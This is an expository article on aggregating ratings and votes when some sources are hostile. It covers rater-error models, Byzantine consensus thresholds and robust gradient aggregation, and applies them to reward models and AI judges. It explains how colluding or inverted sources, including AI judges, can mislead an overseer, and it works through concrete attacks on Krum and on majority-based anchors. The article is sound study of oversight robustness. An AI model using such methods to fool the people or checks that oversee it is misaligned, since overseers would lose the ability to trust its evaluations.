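# Honest majorities and trusted anchors: aggregating oversight from partly hostile sources

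## The problem and why ratings alone cannot settle it

Judgment aggregation is the task of forming one verdict from many reports, some of which may be wrong. A website does this when it uses readers' votes to separate spam from ordinary comments. Servers in a network do it when they must agree on one value even though an attacker controls some of them. An AI company does it when it trains a model on the ratings that people or other models give its answers. A *source* is any person or system that supplies a judgment. Independent mistakes by well-meaning sources tend to cancel out as reports accumulate, but errors from hostile sources may not, because they can all point the same way.

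Suppose that five raters give a thumbs up or a thumbs down to six answers from a chatbot.

| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | up | up | down | up | down | down |
| A2 | up | up | down | up | down | down |
| A3 | up | up | down | up | down | down |
| B1 | down | down | up | down | up | up |
| B2 | down | down | up | down | up | down |

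The raters fall into two blocks that contradict each other on every answer except 6, where B2 sides with block A. If block A is honest, answers 1, 2 and 4 are good, the three A raters got everything right, B1 got everything wrong, and B2 got one answer right by accident. If block B is honest, answers 3, 5 and 6 are good, B1 got everything right, B2 made one mistake, and the A raters got all six answers wrong.

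Suppose an honest rater is right nine times in ten and a hostile one only one time in ten. If block A is honest, 29 of the 30 votes each had probability 0.9, and the other, B2's vote on answer 6, had probability 0.1. The probability of getting exactly this table is then 0.9²⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0047. If block B is honest, each vote has the same probability as before, so the probability of the table is again about 0.0047.

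Siding with block A because it has three members may well be sensible, but doing so assumes that hostile raters are in the minority. Nothing in the table supports that assumption, and anyone who can easily open accounts can make it false.

### The mirror symmetry

This does not depend on the particular numbers. Let the true label of item *j* be *x_j*, either +1 (good) or −1 (bad). Rater *i* reports *x_j* with probability *p_i* and the opposite label with probability 1 − *p_i*.

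Now build a mirror world. Reverse every true label, so that *x_j* becomes −*x_j*, and replace every *p_i* by 1 − *p_i*. In the mirror world rater *i* reports the old value *x_j* only by being wrong, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *p_i*) = *p_i*.

Each report therefore has the same probability in both worlds. If the raters err independently, the probability of the whole table is the product of these probabilities, so it is also the same. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2016) states the symmetry for a looser model in which the chance of a right answer may differ for every pair of rater and question, so allowing for hard questions does not remove it.

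The *orientation* is the choice of which of the two mirror-image readings to take as true, and the *honest direction* is the correct choice. More data of the same kind cannot reveal the honest direction. From a thousand more answers rated by the same five people, the overseer could learn very precisely how closely each rater follows each block. But every new vote is equally probable in a world and in its mirror, so the overseer's initial odds between the two never change.

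In *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) consider one assessor who sorts cases into two categories. The statistician begins with a flat prior, which treats all values of the error rates and the true proportions as equally plausible. The best estimate of the share of cases that truly belong in the first category is then exactly one half, whatever the assessor reports. It is the same whether the assessor puts eight out of ten cases there or eight thousand out of ten thousand. Swartz and colleagues regard using such a prior as nonsensical model building, since neither the prior nor the data can distinguish an assessor who is mostly right from one who is mostly wrong.

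One might hope that a richer description of the items would help. Suppose the overseer records the length of each answer and fits a model in which length predicts quality. Duan, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes*, study models of this type for error-prone diagnoses in health records, and the symmetry survives there too: the mirror reading simply reverses the sign of every coefficient. If longer answers are better on one reading, shorter answers are better on the other. An overseer who already knew that longer answers tend to be better could choose between them. So, often, could one who knew that most answers are good, because the mirror turns a world with 70% good answers into a world with 30%. Either fact would have to come from outside the ratings. (In the table above the second fact would be useless,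 since both readings make three answers good.)

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard statistical model of rater error comes from medicine and predates the web. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their data, which Swartz and colleagues reprint, come from five anaesthetists who read forms on 45 patients and graded each from 1 to 4 for fitness to undergo a general anaesthetic. The first anaesthetist graded every patient three times, some weeks apart.

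In the full model, each rater has a table of probabilities showing how often they report each possible category for each true category. With two categories, the table reduces to two numbers, how often the rater approves good items and how often they reject bad ones. The simpler version used in the derivation above, with a single number *p_i* per rater, is called the one-coin Dawid–Skene model.

Dawid and Skene fitted the model with expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. It starts with a guess at the true labels and estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their reports with the guess. It then uses those error rates to recompute the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate and negative weight to raters who seem to be wrong more often than right. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

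The model has the mirror symmetry, and with more than two categories it has more symmetries. Swartz and colleagues point out that *m* categories allow *m*! relabellings with equal likelihood, which makes 24 for the anaesthetists' four-category scale. EM's answer therefore depends on the initial guess. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) starts its version from the majority vote. On the table of five raters, that start leads to block A. Starting from the reversed votes would mirror every step and lead to block B, with exactly the same likelihood. The assumption of an honest majority thus enters at the program's first step, where a user may never notice it.

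### Honest, noisy, inverted and coordinated sources

An *honest source* may make mistakes, but its reports lean towards the truth or the standard the overseer intends. When choosing between two labels, it is right more than half the time. A *noisy source* is right exactly half the time, so its reports carry no information. An *inverted source* systematically reports the opposite of the truth.

A single accuracy figure can mislead when a source errs more on good items than on bad ones, or the reverse, as many sources do. Youden's *J* addresses this by subtracting the source's false-positive rate from its true-positive rate. A rater who approves 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has *J* = 0.5. A rater who approves 60% of both has *J* = 0 and is noisy, because the approvals don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. A rater with a negative *J* misleads on balance.

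Inverted sources are far more useful than noisy ones, because a source has to track the truth to reliably report its opposite. Once the overseer recognises the inversion and flips the reports, a rater who was right 10% of the time becomes one who is right 90% of the time. Flipping the reports of a rater who guesses at random doesn't make them any more accurate. Raykar and Yu therefore measure quality as *J* squared, so that only noisy raters score near zero. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011), a paper on readers who vote on web comments, uses (2*p* − 1)², which is equivalent in the one-coin model and gives raters who are right 10% and 90% of the time the same score of 0.64.

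The difficulty for the overseer is recognising the inversion. Swartz and colleagues advise swapping a very poor assessor's diagnoses instead of discarding them, but in their example, finding out that the assessor is that poor requires a prohibitively expensive gold standard. The ratings alone show how strongly a rater agrees or disagrees with the others, but not which camp tends to be right. The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues has the same ambiguity. It estimates the labels from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the ratings, but if *v* is such an eigenvector then so is −*v*, and the two give opposite verdicts on every comment. Ghosh and colleagues choose between them by assuming that the site knows one rater who is right more than half the time.

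How common inverted sources are depends on who is rating. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that crowdsourcing workers at worst answer at random. But those workers mostly have no stake in the result, whereas Ghosh and colleagues start from websites where trolls vote down good posts. Inversion also happens without malice. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven AI models on whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. *J* was zero or negative in seven of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set they tested, and all seven involved the harder questions with no reference answer. A statistical model that assumed a positive *J* ranked correct answers below incorrect ones more often than not in those seven combinations and in no others. These results suggest that difficulty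 alone can invert a judge's ratings, but they don't establish a general rate of inversion, because the judges were small (1 to 32 billion parameters) and the harder set had only 100 questions.

Coordinated sources are harder to describe because they need not have a fixed accuracy. A *Byzantine source* may behave in any way, including coordinating with others. *n* usually denotes the number of sources, and *f* the largest number that may be Byzantine. The *honest fraction*, α, is the share of sources, or of data, that is honest.

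Byzantine sources can use a subtler strategy than inverting their ratings. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe hostile raters who match the honest raters in every statistical respect, including harshness, error rate and agreement with one another, but apply the copied ratings to a shuffled list of items. When fewer than half of the raters are honest, the overseer cannot tell the two groups apart without personally rating some items. If only a quarter are honest, there can be three hostile groups of this kind, and four explanations fit the data instead of two.

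Coordination also breaks the assumption of independent errors, even when it is unintentional. As Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, AI judges share training data, designs and ways of failing, so a method that treats them as independent counts the same evidence several times. Modelling the dependence does not by itself remove the mirror, because swapping the joint vote patterns that a model predicts for good and bad items gives another model that fits equally well.

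### Where AI training meets the problem

In *learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. People cannot rate every answer, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, on the judgments they have and use it to score the first model's behaviour during training. An orientation error at this stage would give the reward the wrong sign, and further training would make the model steadily better at what the overseer does not want.

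*Scalable oversight* methods let a weaker overseer supervise a system whose work the overseer cannot fully check. A *gold label* is a label that the overseer has checked and treats as correct. Gold labels break the symmetry because they can't be reversed, but they are scarcest where oversight is hardest. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) addresses the case where AI judges grade complex output and no answer key exists. Even on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers from AI assistants, human experts agreed only about 80% of the time on which answer was better or whether the two tied.

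### Anchors

An *anchor* is information or an assumption that is trusted before aggregation and selects the orientation. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three anchors that users of the Dawid–Skene model typically adopt. They assume that every rater is right at least half the time, that this holds for the raters on average, or that it holds for one particular rater.

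In the table of five raters, the verdicts depend on which assumption we choose. The assumption about every rater fits neither reading. A1 and B1 disagree on all six answers, which would happen with probability at most 1/64 if they were independent and each right at least half the time. Reports can therefore cast doubt on the belief that everybody is honest without showing who is dishonest. The assumption about the average favours block A, since average accuracy is 63% if block A is honest and 37% if block B is. Trusting one particular rater favours that rater's block, so trusting B1 reverses every verdict reached by favouring block A.

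Current tools for AI judges rely on such assumptions too. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combines the scores of several AI judges without any human labels and weights each judge by an estimated reliability that must be positive. A judge that answers at random gets almost no weight, as it should. But the model doesn't allow negative reliability, so the method could not use an inverted judge's scores by flipping them. If most of the panel were inverted in the same way, the fitted ranking would presumably be reversed.

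The literature offers several other possible anchors. Distributed computing and distributed machine learning rely on a large enough share of the sources being honest. An overseer may instead hold a *trusted set*, a small collection of gold labels or verified data, or wait for outcomes that show who was right. Another option is a rater of known reliability. This is a stronger requirement than an *authenticated rater*, whose reports the overseer can tie to one known identity but who may still be lying. Some methods assume that honest and hostile sources leave different patterns in their reports, and some proposals for scalable oversight have AI systems argue before a judge whom the overseer trusts. All of these can fail. When the failure comes from too many hostile sources, the *breakdown point* is the hostile fraction at which the method can no longer give any useful guarantee.

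## How many honest participants distributed consensus needs

Distributed consensus, in which computers must agree on one value even though some may be faulty or hostile, arose from the design of fault-tolerant machines. An engineer who distrusts any single processor can run the same calculation on several and take the majority output. This works only if the healthy processors all start from the same input, but a faulty clock or radar can give different readings to different processors. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) worked out how many faults such a group can survive. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recast the problem as a story about an army and gave Byzantine faults their name.

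Researchers usually call the sources in this setting participants, because they exchange messages as well as supply values. A participant is honest if it follows the agreed procedure, or *protocol*. This is a weaker condition than honesty in a rater, since an honest participant may start from a false value and pass it on faithfully.

Everyone who looked at the table of five raters saw the same votes. In a network, however, a Byzantine participant can send "up" to one participant and "down" to another, which is why consensus with unsigned messages requires more than two thirds of the participants to be honest, instead of a simple majority.

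### Three generals fail and four succeed

Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues set two requirements:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

Computer scientists call this task *broadcast*. We assume for now that the messages are unsigned, so a lieutenant knows who sent each one but cannot prove to anyone else what it contained.

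With three generals, a single traitor can defeat any protocol. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a traitorous Lieutenant 2 can tell Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. A traitorous commander can instead order Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 receives exactly the same messages as before and attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

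Further questions don't help Lieutenant 1, because a traitor who lies consistently can keep the two situations looking alike to him. Pease and colleagues proved that the impossibility holds even with unlimited rounds of messages. Lieutenant 1 is in much the same position as the overseer with two blocks of raters, because in both cases there are two possible liars and the reports fit either possibility equally well.

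The limit carries over to larger groups. Suppose some protocol let 3*f* generals survive *f* traitors. Three real generals could then act out that protocol, each playing the parts of *f* imaginary ones. One real traitor would control only *f* imaginary generals, which the protocol can survive, so the three real generals could reach agreement despite the traitor, which is impossible. Agreement with unsigned messages therefore requires *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Lamport and colleagues show that the same number is needed even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

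Four generals can survive one traitor with the following procedure:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the order was.
3. Each lieutenant now holds three reports of the order and follows the majority, or retreats if there is none.

If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 receives the true order from both the commander and Lieutenant 2, and something arbitrary from Lieutenant 3, so the true order wins two to one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they received, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same result, though they may never learn who the traitor was.

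For larger *f*, Lamport and colleagues apply the procedure recursively, so that each relayed report becomes a small broadcast of its own. This takes *f* + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. With ten generals, three of them traitors, it can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages.

The procedure also assumes that a lieutenant can tell when a message is missing. In practice, this requires a known maximum delivery time and participants whose clocks roughly agree. A network with these properties is *synchronous*.

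### Signed messages

A digital signature is a piece of data that only one participant can produce and everyone else can check. Signatures remove the ambiguity that made agreement impossible for the three generals. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, because he cannot forge the commander's signature. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants forward them to each other, see that he signed both, and fall back on the default.

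Extending this to more participants takes some care. A post on the blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) starts with a natural protocol for one traitor. The sender signs a value in round 1, everyone forwards it in round 2, and anyone who has seen exactly one value accepts it. If the sender is the traitor, it can break this protocol by staying silent in round 1 and sending a signed value to only some of the participants in round 2. Those participants accept the value, while the others have seen nothing and choose the default, and no round remains for them to compare what they received.

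Dolev and Strong (1982) closed this gap in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* by demanding more signatures as time passes:

1. In round 1, the sender signs a value and sends it to everyone.
2. In round *k*, a participant accepts a value only if it carries valid signatures from *k* different participants, including the sender. The participant then adds a signature and forwards the value to everyone in the next round.
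3. After round *f* + 1, a participant who has accepted exactly one value decides on it. A participant who has accepted none, or more than one, chooses the default.

This works because all honest participants finish with the same values and so make the same decision. If an honest participant accepts a value before the last round, it still has time to forward the value, so every other honest participant accepts it too. A value accepted in the last round carries *f* + 1 signatures. At most *f* of them belong to Byzantine participants, so at least one honest participant signed the value earlier and has already sent it to everyone. If the sender is honest, only one value ever carries the sender's signature, and every honest participant decides on it.

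Suppose *f* = 2, and the sender and one helper are Byzantine. If they show an honest participant a value with both their signatures in round 3, the participant rejects it because round 3 requires three signatures. If they show it in round 2, the participant accepts it, adds a third signature and sends it to everyone in time for round 3.

Participants never need to forward more than two values, since two are enough to show that the sender is faulty. Dolev and Strong could therefore keep the number of messages to the order of *n*². They also proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than *f* + 1 rounds, even if the faulty participants only fail to relay messages.

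No step of the argument requires the honest participants to outnumber the Byzantine ones. If 98 of 100 participants are conspiring, the two honest ones will still agree. For the signatures to work, though, everyone must start with a trusted, correct list of who owns which key. Roughgarden points out in lecture notes that the one-third limit applies to synchronous networks without such a list, so it does not contradict Dolev and Strong's result.

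The guarantee covers only those who take part throughout. A chain of two signatures counts in round 2 but not in round 3, and a participant cannot later prove to an outsider when the chain arrived. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2025) examines what this means for outside readers, such as merchants who watch a blockchain for payments. If the readers only listen, a Byzantine half can simulate two complete and apparently honest runs with different outcomes and show one to each reader. Each reader must accept the run it is shown, because the protocol has to keep producing results even when the other half is hostile. An overseer who reads a committee's verdict without joining the exchange is in the same position, and needs an honest majority even when every message is signed.

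### Why some goals still need an honest majority

In a broadcast, one participant has a value to share, whereas raters each begin with their own opinion. The natural requirement for raters is *strong validity*, which means that if all honest participants start with the same value, that value must be the outcome. Katz remarks in lecture notes that this version of the problem makes sense only if *f* < *n*/2, and leaves the reason as an exercise.

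The reason is a mirror argument. Suppose the participants are split into two equal halves, L and R. Everyone in L is honest and starts with 0. Everyone in R is Byzantine but runs the protocol faithfully as though their input were 1. Strong validity requires the outcome to be 0.

Now suppose R is the honest half and starts with 1, while L is Byzantine but runs the protocol correctly on 0. Every participant sends the same messages as before, with the same signatures, so the outcome must be the same. But strong validity now requires the outcome to be 1, so no protocol can satisfy both requirements. Signatures don't help, because they show who sent a message and nobody in this attack misrepresents that. A hostile majority can mount the same attack if some of its members act as the second half and the rest help the honest side.

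One more honest participant breaks the symmetry. With *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 and a synchronous network, everyone can broadcast their input using signatures and then take the majority of the *n* results. The honest participants all see the same list, and if they all started with the same value, that value has the majority. Random choices can reduce the number of rounds below *f* + 1. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes a protocol for *n* = 2*f* + 1 that takes ten rounds on average, however large the group, if the attacker must choose in advance whom to corrupt.

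Published limits for signed consensus therefore differ according to the goal. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) note an exception in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. Strong validity can survive any number of Byzantine participants if one distinguished participant hands out and signs all the inputs, because the signatures replace the honest majority as the anchor. A hostile half then can't claim the opposite input unless that participant signed it too, in which case strong validity no longer dictates the outcome.

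### Quorums in practical protocols

Messages on real networks sometimes arrive later than the designers allowed for. Dwork and colleagues model this as *partial synchrony*, in which either a maximum delay exists but is unknown, or a known maximum holds only after some unknown time. A protocol must never let honest participants reach conflicting decisions, however late messages arrive, and it must finish once delays stay within the maximum.

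Signatures no longer lower the threshold under these conditions. Suppose there are three participants, A, B and C, where C is Byzantine and the network is delaying all messages between A and B. C signs a message telling A that its value is 0 and another telling B that it is 1. In a synchronous network, A and B would compare the signatures and catch C. Here A cannot wait for B indefinitely, because B might be faulty and never answer. A may therefore agree with C on 0 while B agrees with C on 1.

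Many practical protocols prevent such splits with *quorums*, groups of participants large enough for their matching votes to justify a decision. A quorum's size, *q*, has to satisfy two conditions.

The first is that the protocol can finish. The *f* Byzantine participants may never vote, so a quorum cannot require more than the remaining *n* − *f* votes:

*q* ≤ *n* − *f*.

The second is that two quorums can never support different values. Two groups of size *q* drawn from *n* participants share at least 2*q* − *n* members. Honest participants vote for only one value in a given round, but Byzantine participants may vote for both. The overlap must therefore be too large to consist entirely of Byzantine participants:

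2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1.

Substituting the largest permitted quorum, *q* = *n* − *f*, into the second condition gives *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. At the minimum, *n* = 3*f* + 1, a quorum has 2*f* + 1 members, and two quorums share at least

2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

of them, so at least one honest participant belongs to both. Pease and colleagues used the same count in their 1980 proof, where any two groups larger than (*n* + *f*)/2 share more than *f* members.

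For *f* = 1 there are four participants, A, B, C and D, and a quorum has three members. Suppose D is Byzantine and A, B and D have voted for 0. D can also vote for 1, and C may do so honestly, but a third vote for 1 would have to come from A or B, who are honest and have already voted. With only three participants and a quorum of two, a traitor C could support one value with A and the other with B. A quorum of all three would let the traitor block every decision by staying silent. Adding honest participants can also make a quorum too small. Two groups of three out of five may share only one member, who could be the traitor, so five participants need a quorum of four.

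Votes can also split so that no value reaches a quorum, and the participants must then try again without contradicting a decision that someone may already have made. Dwork and colleagues handle this with locks. In each attempt, a leader proposes a value, along with signed statements from *n* − *f* participants that they find it acceptable. Participants who receive the proposal lock the value, meaning they will not accept a different one, and confirm this to the leader. The leader decides after 2*f* + 1 confirmations, of which at least *f* + 1 come from honest participants.

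With *n* = 3*f* + 1, this leaves at most 2*f* participants who could call a different value acceptable in a later attempt, one fewer than a leader needs. In the group of four, two honest participants hold the lock, so a different value can get only two of the three supporters it needs. A participant gives up a lock only if it sees proof that a different value gained the necessary support in the same or a later attempt, and no such proof can exist once an honest leader has decided.

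The thresholds depend on the network, on signatures and on the goal:

| Network | Signatures | Goal | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | No | Broadcast, or strong validity | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 |
| Synchronous | Yes | Broadcast among active participants | Any *n* > *f* |
| Synchronous | Yes | Strong validity | *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 |
| Partially synchronous | With or without | Strong validity | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 |
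| Asynchronous (no limit on delays) | With or without | Guaranteed agreement by a deterministic protocol | Impossible, even if a single participant may crash |

Protocols that make random choices can avoid the impossibility in the last row. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) explains that such a protocol can reach agreement with probability 1, although a run that never ends remains possible. All the thresholds in the table also assume a fixed list of participants. That assumption fails if one attacker can join under many names, as may happen in the open networks that Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2021) study in *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting*.

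### Agreement and truth

A group can meet these thresholds and still agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless reading, their solution can only ensure that every processor uses the same one. Similarly, if seven honest raters out of ten all accept the same plausible error, a consensus protocol will deliver the wrong verdict even though it is working correctly.

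In *On the Validity of Consensus*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) distinguish termination, agreement and validity. Termination means that every honest participant eventually decides, and agreement means that no two of them decide differently. A protocol in which everybody always answers 0 satisfies both. Validity rules out such empty solutions by specifying which decisions are admissible. Civit and colleagues prove that under partial synchrony with *n* ≤ 3*f*, a validity condition is achievable only if some fixed answer always satisfies it.

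Strong validity constrains the decision only when all the honest participants start with the same belief, and fallible raters will often disagree. Suppose that *n* = 10 and *f* = 3, and that each of the seven honest raters is independently right 90% of the time. All seven are right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷), and in almost every other case strong validity permits either verdict.

If all ten broadcast their votes and take the majority, they do better. Assuming the three Byzantine raters always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right when at least six of the seven honest raters are. This happens about 85% of the time, which is still less often than a single honest rater is right.

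A larger group would help only if the honest raters are accurate enough. When every Byzantine rater votes for the wrong answer, the expected share of correct votes is α*p*, where α is the fraction of raters who are honest and *p* is the accuracy of an honest rater. A majority vote in a large group is reliable only if α*p* > 1/2. With a third of the raters Byzantine, *p* must exceed 75%.

Late messages make a correct verdict less likely. Under partial synchrony, the participants are guaranteed to agree on only *n* − *f* of the inputs, because they cannot wait for the rest. In the group of ten, the seven votes they count may include all three Byzantine ones, and the verdict is then right only if all four honest raters counted are right. That happens about 66% of the time if lateness is unrelated to accuracy, and less often if the attacker can choose whose votes arrive late.

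*External validity* makes the decision depend on something beyond the participants' opinions. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) credits Cachin, Kursawe, Petzold and Shoup with introducing the condition. *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) formulates it as a requirement that every decision pass a test that all participants know and can run efficiently. In a payment network, the test might check that the owner of the money signed the payment and has not already spent it.

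An honest participant who runs the test can refuse to decide on a value that fails it, even if everyone else is hostile. The honest fraction still matters for reaching a common decision. Quorums can also protect people who did not run the test. If honest participants vote only for values that pass, 2*f* + 1 signed votes for a value include at least *f* + 1 from honest participants who checked it. *Predictions Can Only Help! Communication Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (2026) proves that, in a recent protocol, a certificate for a decision can exist only if the value passes the test.

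An outcome can pass the test even if no honest participant proposed it. If every honest participant proposes the same valid payment and a Byzantine participant proposes a different valid one, external validity permits either. *Efficient Signature-Free Validated Agreement* (2024) notes that protocols with external validity usually do not also guarantee strong validity, but that a protocol for each can easily be combined into one that provides both.

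Every honest participant must also be able to run the test and get the same result. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), which concerns validators that follow the protocol but judge wrongly, stresses this condition. Checking a signature or a formal proof meets the condition, but deciding whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound generally does not, because the participants would again have to compare opinions.

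## How many honest workers Byzantine-robust learning needs

Agreement on a single value is a stricter goal than many systems need. When the reports are numbers, a combined result that lands close to the honest ones may be good enough, and distributed machine learning relies on this. Many machines, called *workers*, train one model together under the direction of a server. They may be processors in a data centre, or phones and hospitals that keep their data to themselves, an arrangement called *federated learning*. The model consists of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and training repeats three steps:

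1. The server sends the current parameters to every worker.
2. Each worker computes a *gradient* on its own data. A gradient contains one number per parameter, showing how the worker's error would change if that parameter changed, so it amounts to a proposed change to the model.
3. The server combines the gradients into one and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

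A Byzantine worker may send any numbers, because of faulty hardware, corrupted data or an attack. The goal is to find the model with the lowest average error on the honest workers' data.

Researchers usually assume that the server is reliable. Consensus with unsigned messages needs more than two thirds of the participants to be honest because a Byzantine participant can tell others different things. A reliable server prevents this, so a simple majority of honest workers can be enough, provided their gradients are similar.

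### Averages, medians and trimmed means

Suppose five workers send gradients for a model with one parameter. Three honest workers send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and two Byzantine workers send −10 each. The mean is −17/5 = −3.4, which has the wrong sign, so a server using it would move the parameter in the wrong direction. The median is 0.9.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one Byzantine worker can control the result of any rule that adds up the gradients with fixed non-zero weights, such as the mean. If a Byzantine worker joined the three honest workers above, whose values sum to 3, it could make the mean −5 by sending 4 × (−5) − 3 = −23. The attacker has to know what the others sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does.

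The median resists this because, whenever *n* > 2*f*, it equals an honest value or lies between two of them. It fails once Byzantine workers are the majority. If the worker who sent 1.1 also turns hostile and sends −10, the five values are −10, −10, −10, 0.9 and 1.0, and the median is −10.

Real models have many parameters, so the *coordinate-wise median* takes the median separately for each one. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The server must discard at least *f* values from each end. In the example, discarding two from each end leaves 0.9, but discarding only one leaves −10, 0.9 and 1.0, whose mean is −2.7. Both rules need *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

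Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested the two rules on the MNIST handwritten digits. They divided the training images at random among 40 workers and made 5% of the workers Byzantine by replacing every label *y* with 9 − *y*, so that a 0 became a 9. With plain averaging, the attack lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%. The hostile gradients were moderate in size rather than extreme.

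Yin and colleagues also show that adding workers cannot remove the damage if the Byzantine share stays the same. Let *δ* be that share and let each of the *n* workers hold *m* data points. The smallest achievable error is then of the order of

*δ*/√*m* + 1/√(*nm*).

Only the second term shrinks as the number of workers, *n*, grows. If each worker has 10,000 data points and a tenth of the workers are hostile, the first term stays at 0.001 however many workers join.

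### Krum and Bulyan

A median treats each parameter separately, while another approach compares whole gradients and looks for one that is close to the others. The obvious version picks the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to the rest, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that two colluding workers can defeat it. Suppose the honest workers again send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. One Byzantine worker sends −100, which moves the mean far from the honest values, and the other sends −24.25, which is then the mean of all five values. The mean has the smallest total squared distance to the values, so the server picks −24.25.

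*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, ignores remote gradients:

1. For each gradient, find the *n* − *f* − 2 other gradients closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the gradient's score.
3. Use the gradient with the lowest score.

Krum needs *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3 workers to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones, so tolerating two takes at least seven workers in total. Suppose five honest workers send 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1, and two Byzantine workers both send −10. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then selects a value with the lowest score. The three middle honest values score 0.015 each. Each Byzantine value has the other at distance zero, but its next two neighbours must be honest, so it scores about 239. A Byzantine gradient can therefore be selected only if it is close to honest ones.

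*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that checking how close gradients are to one another is weak protection when a model has many parameters. If a model has a million parameters and the honest gradients scatter by about 0.01 on each, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 200. A Byzantine worker can send the honest average with one parameter shifted by 9, which is 900 times the usual scatter. Its squared distance from each honest gradient is about 100 + 81 = 181, so it is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another.

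Their remedy, *Bulyan*, combines both approaches:

1. Run Krum repeatedly, each time moving the winner from the pool to a selected set, until the set contains *n* − 2*f* gradients.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the selected values and average the *n* − 4*f* values closest to it.

The shifted gradient may survive the first step, but the second step discards its altered value because it is far from the median for that parameter. For this protection, Bulyan requires *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3, which leaves at least three values to average and means that fewer than a quarter of the workers may be Byzantine.

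| Rule | Workers needed | Workers needed if *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Cannot survive any Byzantine worker | – |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2*f* + 1 | 5 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 2*f* + 1 | 5 |
| Krum | 2*f* + 3 | 7 |
| Bulyan | 4*f* + 3 | 11 |

The numbers in the table come from analyses in which all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution. Krum's guarantee also requires the random scatter of the honest gradients to be small compared with the true gradient. This condition becomes harder to meet as training converges, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero.

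### What κ measures

Meeting a threshold says little about how accurate a rule is. For a common scale, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define (*f*, *κ*)-robustness. Let *F* be the rule, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ the gradients and *S* any set of *n* − *f* workers, with average gradient *x̄*_S. The rule is (*f*, *κ*)-robust if, for every choice of gradients and every such set,

‖*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *x̄*_S‖² ≤ *κ* × (average of ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̄*_S‖² over *S*).

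The left side is the squared error if *S* is the honest group. The right side is the variance within that group multiplied by *κ*. The *robustness coefficient* *κ* therefore bounds the error the Byzantine workers can cause, relative to how much the honest workers disagree with each other. The inequality must hold for every *S* because the server does not know which group is honest.

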